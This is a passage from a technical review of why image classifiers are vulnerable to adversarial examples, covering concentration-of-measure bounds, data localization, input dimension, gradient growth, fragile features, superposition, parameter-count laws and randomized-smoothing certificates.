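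They first tested both methods on Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, for which they could derive the correct answer. If each coordinate can change by up to one standard deviation, the region with 5% of the probability that grows least expands to 26.0%. The half-space method estimated 26.4% and the box method 89.8%. On images, the half-space method gave lower estimates than the box method in every setting they tried. The table shows some of these results.

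| Pictures | Largest change to any value | Region holds at least | Expansion with boxes (2019) | Expansion with half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

In the 8/255 case, the half-space held 5.2% of the test images, so the expansion added only about one percentage point. The estimated limit on robustness rose from 82% to almost 94%, close to the 95% limit implied by the error rate alone. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

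The l-infinity figures do not show which premise of the inevitability argument fails. If images were spread evenly over the cube, the region where the first pixel value is below 0.05 would contain 5% of them, and expanding it by 8/255 would raise that share to only 8.1%. The 6.3% figure is not much lower, so the choice of distance (premise 4) could explain most of the result.

The l2 figures are a cleaner test of premise 3. For an l2 change of 0.98 on CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew from 5.1% to only 6.6%. If images were spread evenly over the cube, any region of that size would grow to at least 79%, by the comparison with Gaussian space used to prove the cube theorem.

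Average brightness helps show why. An l2 change of 0.98 can shift a small picture's average brightness by at most 0.018. Among pictures made of independent random values, average brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so that shift can make most of them as dark as the darkest 5%. But the pixels of a photograph tend to be bright or dark together, and two photographs can easily differ in average brightness by 0.1 or more. The same shift therefore makes a photograph as dark as the darkest 5% only if it was already nearly that dark. The half-space program searches for directions like average brightness, along which photographs vary a lot compared with how far an attacker can push them.

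### Errors that a real classifier would make

A slowly expanding region shows only that a robust classifier exists in principle. The classifier is constructed to give a wrong answer for every picture inside the region and the correct answer for every picture outside it. If the region were the darkest 5% of pictures, the classifier would have to mislabel all of them, even the obvious ones, and correctly label all the others, even those that people can't make out. It is hard to imagine a training method that would produce this. Both groups noted that learning such a classifier might be much harder than showing that it exists, or even infeasible.

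Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that the estimates do not use labels, so reassigning every image to a random class would leave the estimated limit unchanged. They also analyzed a case with two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of the same size. The region that expands least is a half-space on the far side of one cloud, well away from the boundary between the classes, so a classifier with that error region would fail on the points that are easiest to classify correctly.

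Their remedy is to admit only error regions that resemble those of trained classifiers. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The label uncertainty of a picture is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 90% of people choose the official label "cat" and 10% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.2. An even split gives 1. If everyone chooses "dog", the uncertainty is 2, which suggests that the official label is wrong. More than 80% of the test pictures score below 0.1. The pictures that the most robust published models of the time got wrong had an average uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23, depending on the model, so the models tended to fail on pictures that people also found ambiguous.

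Zhang and Evans then repeated the search, but required the region to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an error rate of 8% or more and changes of up to 8/255, the estimated limit on robustness fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best trained model at that error rate reached 66%. The error rate alone would allow 92%, so concentration accounts for roughly 2 points of the shortfall and ambiguous pictures for another 8. The remaining 16 points are unexplained.

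The 82% limit comes from a heuristic search, so a better search could raise it, as half-spaces raised the 2019 estimate. The 0.17 threshold comes from existing models, so the limit applies only to classifiers that make similar mistakes.

Letting the classifier abstain on the most ambiguous pictures helped slightly. When one robust model abstained on the 2% with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Abstaining on 2% of pictures could have raised it to 60.7% at most.

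### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal and colleagues asked which distributions allow a robust classifier. For their two theorems, they use the corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example, scale the inputs to fit inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and assume that no class comes too close to the ball's surface.

Suppose a classifier is wrong, or can be fooled by an l2 change of length at most ε, on at most a share δ of inputs. By the first theorem, at least one class must then be localized, meaning that all but a share δ of the class lies in a volume of at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, every class is localized in this way, with δ replaced by Kδ and C by the volume of the largest region.

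The proof resembles peeling the orange. Since the failure rate averages at most δ over the classes, at least one class has a failure rate of δ or less. Peeling a layer of thickness ε off that class's region leaves its safe points, in the sense used in the sphere theorem's proof. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volume of a set to the volume of its expansion, implies that these points occupy at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume, whatever its shape. For ε = 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions, that is 4 parts in 10¹⁴, and almost all of the class's probability must lie in that small part of the region.

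Pal and colleagues apply the theorem in reverse to argue that photographs are probably localized, because people recognise them well despite small changes. This inference doesn't show how localized they are. The theorem can also imply very little. For example, if 95% of the pictures show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is 95% robust, but C is then the volume of the whole ball.

Localized classes can overlap, so the second theorem also assumes that they are mostly separated. It assumes that each class k has a set S_k containing at least a share 1 − δ of the class, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of any other class's set. Then some classifier fails on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under changes of length ε.

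The classifier gives the label k to every point that is within ε of S_k and not within ε of any other class's set. A member of class k that lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from every other class's set keeps its label after any change of length ε or less, because it stays within ε of S_k and more than ε from the other sets. At most a share δ of the class lies outside S_k, and at most a share γ lies too close to another set, which gives the bound.

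This argument relies only on the separation of the sets, not on their volume. The first theorem then implies that well-separated classes must also be localized.

A robust classifier can exist even when the classes overlap. In another of the paper's examples, the data lie in a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. One class fills a very thin slab around the plane where the first coordinate is 0, and the other fills a thin slab around the plane where the second is 0. The slabs cross, but only a small share of each lies near the crossing. With ε = 0.01, a robust classifier fails on about 2% of inputs, regardless of the number of dimensions. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends both theorems to attacks that alter only a few values of the input.

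### How much of pixel space an image class fills

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization in three image collections. VegSeed has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 has photographs of 30 dishes, and ResynthDB has AI-generated pictures classed by the generator that made them. They shrank the pictures to four sizes, from 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 dimensions) to 96 by 96 pixels (27,648 dimensions).

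For each class they calculated the volume of a box that contains all its pictures. A box aligned with the pixel axes would be nearly as large as the whole cube, because almost every pixel is dark in some picture and bright in another. They therefore aligned the box with the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the pictures vary little along most of these directions, and the box is thin there.

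They express the result as an exponent λ, equal to −ln(volume)/n, so the box's typical side (the geometric mean) has length exp(−λ). The average λ for VegSeed classes rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 1.34, 1.82 and then 2.91 at 96 by 96. The typical side therefore shrank from 0.45 to 0.05 of the cube's side.

| Collection | Class average, 32 by 32 | Class average, 96 by 96 | All classes together, 32 by 32 | All classes together, 96 by 96 |
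|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

These numbers empty the Shafahi bound. A class that fits inside a box of volume exp(−nλ) has a density ceiling of at least exp(nλ). At a mean squared distortion of γ, the leftover region in the theorem shrinks as exp(−πnγ). What the bound subtracts from 1 is therefore at least

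exp(n(λ − πγ)) / (2π√(nγ)),

and the bound says something only if πγ is about as large as λ. In their attack experiments, typical distortions were between 0.0001 and 0.000001. For γ = 0.0001, πγ is 0.0003, while the average λ for VegSeed is 0.80 even at the lowest resolution, about 2,500 times larger. The theorem then guarantees that the probability of an error or an adversarial example is at least 1 minus a number with more than 1,000 digits. At 96 by 96, that number has about 35,000 digits.

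Balancing λ would require large perturbations. For a λ of 0.80, γ would have to be about 0.25, which means changing brightness values by about half of the full range. For a λ of 2.91, it would have to be 0.93, which is close to swapping black and white at every pixel.

The measurement is rough, but its flaws don't all exaggerate localization. A straight-sided box around a curved or hollow class includes a lot of empty space, so the class itself may fill even less of the cube than the box does.

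The shortage of pictures is a more serious problem. A box in 27,648 dimensions has zero volume unless there are more pictures than dimensions, and VegSeed has only 300 per class. The researchers made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. Variants of 300 photographs cannot show the full variety of a kind of seed, and compression removes fine detail, so the box may be too thin. But some alterations may also add variety that the class doesn't have.

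Even 30,000 independent pictures would be barely enough to estimate λ at the highest resolution, because some directions would look too narrow by chance. For Gaussian data, this would inflate λ by about 0.4 at 96 by 96 and by about 0.03 at 32 by 32. The pictures are not independent, which makes the problem worse, so part of the rise in λ with resolution may be an artefact. But for the bound to be useful at the distortions seen in practice, the estimate of λ would have to be thousands of times too large, which is very implausible given how similar neighbouring pixels are.

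Most of the localization is already present before the pictures are divided into classes. At 96 by 96, all the VegSeed pictures together have a λ of 2.31, compared with 2.91 for an average class. For ResynthDB the figures are 2.46 and 2.70. Photographs of any kind fill a tiny part of the cube because they are smooth, and the classes may lie close together within that part. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test separation, which they consider generally intractable for real images, so their measurements don't show whether a robust classifier exists.

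Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, tried to find a way to check separation. They point out that Pal and colleagues' theorems do not include a method for finding the sets S_k in real data. But if each class is a Gaussian cloud, an ellipsoid around its centre can serve as S_k, and one can calculate localization and separation from the clouds' centres and spreads.

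Photographs don't form Gaussian clouds in pixel space, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues pass them through a pretrained network that turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers. They prove that the robustness guarantee weakens gradually as those lists depart from Gaussian clouds. Even when the clouds are well separated, the guarantee carries over to pixels only if small changes to a picture produce limited changes in the network's output.

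## Whether vulnerability grows with input dimension

Real image classes are too localized for the 2018 theorems to guarantee anything about them, but the theorems' prediction could still be right. If concentration of measure causes adversarial examples, large images should be easier to attack than small ones, because they have more dimensions. Researchers have tested this by enlarging small images without adding detail and by shrinking large ones.

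### Enlarging digits by copying pixels

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. With b = 2, a digit grows from 28 by 28 pixels (784 dimensions) to 56 by 56 (3,136 dimensions). They proved that the enlargement does not change how robust a classifier can be, once distances are scaled by b. If, for every classifier of the original digits, at least a share p of a class has an adversarial example within an l2 distance ε, then for every classifier of the enlarged digits, at least the same share has one within bε. The reverse also holds.

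The proof turns a classifier for either size into a classifier for the other. An enlarged-digit classifier can classify an original digit after each pixel is copied into a b × b block, which multiplies the length of any change by b. An original-digit classifier can classify an enlarged digit after each block is averaged into one pixel, which divides the length of any change by at least b. The squared length and the number of pixels both grow by a factor of b², so the mean squared distortion needed to fool the best possible classifier stays the same.

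Trained networks did not all follow this pattern. After ordinary training, classifiers of enlarged digits were much easier to fool than classifiers of the originals. The best possible robustness had not changed, so Shafahi and colleagues blamed the training process. When they used adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, the l2 distance needed to fool a network doubled as the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels per side and doubled again from 56 to 112, as it should for the best possible classifier. They suspected that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because any network that averages each block before classifying would show it too, however fragile the network was.

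Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 by 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have the same number of classes (ten) and almost the same number of dimensions (3,072). The photograph classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference. They attributed at least part of the difference to the density ceiling, which they expected to be lower for photographs because neighbouring pixels are less alike than in enlarged digits. The later half-space estimates cast doubt on this explanation because they suggest that concentration barely limits robustness on CIFAR-10.

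### The same pictures at four sizes

Copying pixels to enlarge an image adds no new information, whereas a sharper photograph shows more detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore shrank large pictures from VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The content stays the same while the number of dimensions varies 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000.

For each collection and size, they trained four kinds of classifier: the convolutional networks MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50, and a small network on top of CLIP, OpenAI's pretrained image encoder. Each kind came in four versions: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, one that compressed every picture as a JPEG before classifying it, and one that first passed the picture through an AI denoiser. That makes 16 networks for each combination of collection and size, and 192 in all. They trained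 and tested each network on pictures of only one size.

The attack was a step-by-step search like the one on the two spheres, and it stopped as soon as the label was wrong. The researchers recorded the mean squared distortion at that point. For each network, they then found the distortion needed to fool it on 90% of the test pictures it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure, in millionths, for the most robust of the 16 networks at each size.

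| Collection | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 22-fold |

The distortion fell at every step, and it also fell for success rates other than 90%. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was ResynthDB at 400 pixels, where CLIP with JPEG compression did best.

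Some of these distortions are extremely small. A value of 3.3 millionths amounts to changing every brightness value by 0.0018, which is less than half the step between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture would erase a change spread that evenly. The networks also generally classify larger pictures more accurately when nobody is attacking. Against a very weak attacker, a network for large pictures may therefore make fewer mistakes overall.

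### How steep a fall would geometry produce?

Two simple cases help to interpret the falls. If the extra pixels were only copies of existing ones, the mean squared distortion needed to fool the best possible classifier would not change, and the l2 length would grow 6.25-fold (the square root of 39). If images were spread evenly over the cube, a fixed l2 distance would be enough to fool it in any number of dimensions, so the mean squared distortion would fall 39-fold.

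The results lie between these cases. Converted to l2 lengths, the perturbations grew from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30 and from 0.93 to 1.25 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is calculated from the published figures.

The fall in distortion varied more for individual networks than for the best ones. On Food-30, the distortion fell between 5-fold and 28-fold for all 16 combinations of network and defence. On ResynthDB it fell between 6-fold and about 340-fold, and for seven of the 16 it clearly fell by more than 39-fold, so even the l2 distance shrank. Evenly spread data would not force such a steep fall. As with the enlarged digits, part of the trend probably arises because networks fall further short of the best possible robustness as the pictures grow.

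The adversarial training may have contributed to the increase in vulnerability. Its attacks took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 for every picture size. If step size means l2 length, as is usual for this kind of attack, no training example moved farther than 2. That limits the distortion to 326 millionths at 64 pixels per side and 8 millionths at 400, so the networks for large pictures trained against much fainter changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks without adversarial training also became easier to fool.

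CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the encoder's input had the same number of dimensions throughout. The distortion needed to fool the CLIP classifiers still fell by a factor of 5 to 26 on Food-30 and ResynthDB. Something other than the size of the network's input must have caused this drop, perhaps the finer detail in the pictures.

### Forcing a particular wrong answer

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks.

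The region with the desired label may cover much less than half of the cube, so their proof uses the two-stage expansion that Mahloujifar and colleagues applied to error regions. Suppose the target label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube. Expanding its region by an l2 distance of √(ln(1/V₀)/π) is enough to cover half of the cube. Expanding it by a further distance e leaves out at most exp(−πe²) of the cube. If the density ceiling of the original class is U, then a random member of that class is within the combined distance of the target region with a probability of at least

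1 − U · exp(−πe²).

The extra distance needed to choose the label is the first expansion, which does not depend on the number of dimensions. For a label that covers 1% of the cube, it is 1.21. If the allowed mean squared distortion stays fixed, e grows with the square root of the dimension, and the extra 1.21 eventually becomes negligible. But e can stay fixed for evenly spread data. With e = 1.6, choosing the label raises the mean squared distortion in the bound about threefold in any number of dimensions.

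Localization makes this theorem uninformative, as it does the original, because U is enormous for real images. The theorem also assumes that every label keeps at least a fixed share of the cube as the dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this reasonable because the average share is 1 divided by the number of labels. But a network could give nearly all noise-like pictures the same label, leaving the other labels with tiny shares.

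The prediction was tested on the most robust networks. At 64 pixels per side, targeted attacks needed about 3.5 to 3.8 times the distortion of untargeted ones, averaged over target labels. At 400 pixels, the ratio was 2.3 on VegSeed and 2.6 on Food-30. On ResynthDB, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels but rose to 3.9 at 400. For the hardest target label, the ratio at 400 pixels was between 3.2 and 6.5. In practice, attacks could reach every target label from every original class.

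Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the rise on ResynthDB is numerical noise, since the distortions there are so small. Under the theorem, another explanation is possible. The untargeted l2 distance hardly grew on ResynthDB, so a fixed extra distance for choosing the label need not become negligible. The extra l2 distance for a targeted attack actually grew from about 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB and from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30, and fell only on VegSeed, from 2.7 to 2.3. Choosing the label is feasible at every size tested, but the evidence that the extra distance becomes relatively smaller in high dimensions is mixed.

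### What other explanations predict

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the structure of real images or the networks. The table lists what other explanations of adversarial examples imply about how vulnerability changes with image size. The entries for fragile features and superposition are inferences, because the studies behind those explanations did not vary image size.

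| Explanation | If extra pixels are copies | If extra pixels add detail |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the data | The best possible robustness does not change | It falls only if classes spread out enough along the new dimensions |
| Large gradients in the network | The distortion needed falls in proportion to the dimension, unless training prevents it | The same |
| Fragile features | No change, because there are no new features | Robustness falls if the detail adds fragile features |
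| Superposition | No change, unless the network stores more features | Robustness falls if the network stores more features in the same number of internal dimensions |

### Gradients that grow with the image

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argued that adversarial vulnerability comes from the classifiers rather than the images. They pointed out that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so images should become easier to classify.

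Their explanation starts with how engineers set up a network before training. A single artificial neuron adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. To keep the neuron's output at a steady size, engineers choose random weights of typical size 1/√d. Random noise of size ε on every input then changes the output by only about ε, because most of the effects cancel. But an attacker can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so all d effects add up. The total change is about d · ε/√d, or ε√d, which grows with the size of the image.

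Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in a wide class of untrained networks, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged. The proof covers ordinary convolutional networks but not those with residual connections, such as ResNet-50. It concerns the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to small changes in the input. The gradient's l2 length does not depend on the input dimension, so a change of a given l2 length has about the same effect on a small image as on a large one.

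For the resolution experiments, this implies a 39-fold fall in mean squared distortion, the same as for evenly spread data, so those experiments cannot distinguish a geometric cause from large gradients. Copying pixels can separate the two causes because it leaves the limit set by the data unchanged.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether vulnerability grows with input dimension on CIFAR-10. They enlarged the images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the networks were equally accurate at every size, but their gradients still grew with the square root of the dimension, and the networks became easier to fool. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence on dimension and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Networks with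 the same accuracy were then about equally robust at every size. Copying pixels added no information to the images, so the growth in vulnerability here came from training.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Adversarially trained networks achieved a much better combination of accuracy and robustness on the original pictures, which had 256 pixels per side, than on the smaller versions. This is hard to reconcile with a law that more dimensions always mean less robustness. It also differs from the results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks became more fragile as pictures grew. The training attacks may be one reason for the difference, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the same limit on the change per pixel at every size.

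Large gradients do not fully explain vulnerability either. The theorem describes untrained networks, and training can change their gradients. Even after adversarial training, the gradients remained much larger on test images than on training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that networks may revert towards their untrained behaviour on inputs unlike the training examples.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

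Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks learn fragile features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises these as patterns that predict the correct label on ordinary pictures but do not survive small perturbations. People may not notice such patterns, but a network that relies on them becomes more accurate.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) cites an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who altered pictures to make a network label them wrongly, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. To a person, many of the training examples would have looked like a dog labelled "cat". The new network still classified ordinary pictures correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the wrong class.

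Concentration of measure gives no reason to expect this, because it implies only that some error is nearby, not what the change leading to that error contains. The experiment is evidence for a cause that the geometric theorems leave out, though it does not refute them.

Fragile features could also help explain why the three collections differ. A classifier can tell the generators in ResynthDB apart only by the faint traces each one leaves in its pictures. These classifiers were the easiest to fool at every size, and the distortion needed to fool them fell most steeply as size increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that weak cues may amplify the effect of dimension. But fragile features do not explain why ordinary networks become easier to fool after pixel copying, which adds no features.

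### Interference between features in superposition

In a network with superposition, feature directions are not all perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so this interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their effects on one target feature add up.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 internal dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features are active less often, the network stores more of them. The networks that stored more features were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features. All the networks had 100 inputs, so input dimension cannot explain the differences, but the input data varied in how often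 features were active.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence. They examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that describes internal activity as a combination of a few features. The activity of robust versions was easier to reconstruct, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

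Elimadi used the same toy setup to connect superposition with fragile features. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak, and the weak ones represented fragile features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, even at settings where an ordinarily trained network kept all 100. The strong features were 30 times stronger than the weak ones, so the experiment demonstrates the idea clearly but is a poor guide to natural images, where the division is probably less sharp.

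*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports the most controlled test. Each input consisted of several groups of numbers, and the correct label was the group with the largest total, so the researchers could recalculate it after every attack. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than labels, attacks succeeded. When it had as many dimensions as labels, it stored the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example.

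That contrast does not by itself rule out the geometric explanation, because a network with enough dimensions can solve this task perfectly. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, whatever the geometry. Two other results are more specific to interference. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. In the other result, attacks transferred between independently trained networks 98% of the time when patterns in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, but only 5% of the time when the arrangement could vary. Concentration predicts how close errors are, but it does not predict which inputs an attacker should change or explain why transfer should depend on how networks arrange their features.

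Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, they measured the correlation between how class directions interfere with each other in that layer and how attacks shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. They concluded that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

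*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) provides evidence that robust networks do not always have less superposition. It estimates how many features a network effectively uses before and after adversarial training. In two-class tasks, this number rose by up to a factor of two, while in ten-class tasks it often fell, by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. A network with spare capacity may therefore become more robust by adding features, a possibility the toy models do not show.

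### The size of a network's own class regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation that does not require images to be evenly spread. They study the region of all inputs that a network confidently labels "cat", not just those that show real cats. This region includes pictures that look like noise to a person. If it extends in almost every direction, most images will be close to it.

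They measured the dimension of such regions with a statistic that counts the directions in which a sample varies substantially. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the regions had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class had about 10. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, but even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions.

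The link between high dimension and fragility is a correlation, and the sampling method may partly create it. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and change it until the network is more than 90% confident in the chosen class. In a fragile network a tiny change is enough, so the samples remain almost as varied as the noise. Fragility could therefore cause the samples' high dimension, rather than result from it.

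Their theoretical model also gives distances much larger than those of real adversarial examples. It treats a class region as an ellipsoid and calculates its distance from a random point. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the typical l2 distance falls from about 22 to about 7, but the attacks in their robustness comparison can move an image by at most 1.7.

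## Geometric limits on model size and on certified robustness

The theorems of 2018 covered every possible classifier. Other researchers used the same geometry to make narrower claims, none of which rules out a robust classifier. Some of these claims give a minimum number of parameters that a robust model needs, and others limit what one particular method can prove about a classifier.

### A price in parameters

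Fitting n data points generally takes about n adjustable parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting the points smoothly can take about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions.

The Lipschitz constant L measures smoothness here, as in the smooth-generator theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. It is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input. A small L makes a classifier with clear-cut scores robust, because a small l2 change to a picture cannot change the score much.

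The "universal law of robustness" applies to a function with p parameters that fits n noisy training labels closely enough to have memorised some of the noise. If each input has d values, the function's Lipschitz constant L must be at least of order √(nd/p). CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each. About 50,000 parameters might be enough to fit the labels, but L would then be at least about 55. Reducing L to about 1 would take about 150 million parameters.

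The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means a form of concentration of measure. With typical distances scaled to about 1, the output of any function with Lipschitz constant L must lie within t of its average, except with probability at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this. The law also covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions, which could represent the classes, even though a mixture need not satisfy isoperimetry itself. The law also requires the parameters to stay within reasonable bounds.

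The proof is short if the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and constants are dropped:

1. Pick one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. Its average output is either at most 0 or at least 0. Take the case of at most 0.
2. Wherever the function outputs +1, it is at least 1 above its average. By isoperimetry, such inputs have a total probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
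3. About half of the n labels are +1, so the function has to hit this rare set about n/2 times. The probability of that is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
4. A class of functions with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. The chance that any of them fits the data is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
5. This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently L is at least about √(nd/p).

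The law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a function can fit them with a smooth bump of the right height at each point. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, so fitting n points takes n(d + 1) parameters. But this function outputs zero except near the training points, so it is useless for new pictures. Having enough parameters for a smooth fit therefore does not guarantee a good robust classifier.

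### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is 47 million. Because digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an effective dimension, which is roughly the number of those ways. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law's estimate matches these results loosely, though better than the 60,000 parameters that would be enough just to fit the training data.

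Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative". The law is about l2 smoothness and training error, while the experiments measured l-infinity robustness on test digits. The published constants are also too large to apply literally. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the formal theorem guarantees nothing without millions of images.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The estimate multiplied the dataset's 14 million images by an effective dimension roughly 100 times smaller than the 200,000 values in each image. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, so the paper suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

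That estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a study that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached. They have a reason to distrust such low figures, since data packed into a small region can behave as if its dimension were higher. But robustness benchmarks also use a version of ImageNet with only 1.28 million training images, which lowers the requirement. Depending on these choices, the requirement is between about 50 million and 100 billion parameters.

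Much of the law depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that on general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites that paper's lower bound on L, which holds for any bounded distribution and is of order n^(1/d). For 14 million points, n^(1/d) is 1.5 in 40 dimensions and 1.005 in 3,072 dimensions, so it hardly grows with the data. Bubeck and Sellke mention that one can also avoid their law by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise.

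### Certifying a prediction by vote

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter a classifier's answer on a given input. Randomized smoothing produces certificates for any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if a share p₁ of all possible noisy copies of a picture receives the winning label, no l2 change to the picture shorter than σ · z can alter the vote. Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p₁ of the curve's area to its left. The worst case is a classifier with a single flat boundary, because of all regions that hold a share p₁ of the noise, the one behind a flat boundary loses its share fastest as the picture moves towards the boundary. That boundary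 is σ · z away, so the winning label keeps its majority until the picture reaches it.

An l-infinity change of size r can have an l2 length of r√d, so the l-infinity certificate is the l2 certificate divided by √d. The table shows the results for σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99%, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger images are 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet.

| | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
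|---|---|---|
| √d | 55 | 388 |
| Certified l2 radius | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Certified l-infinity radius | 5.4/255 | 0.76/255 |
| l-infinity change in the usual benchmark | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Noise σ needed to certify that change | 0.75 | 2.6 |

For the larger image, the certificate covers a change of less than one brightness level. Certifying the benchmark change would require noise with a standard deviation 2.6 times the range from black to white, and the classifier would still have to classify 99% of the noisy copies correctly.

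### Three proofs that other noise does not help

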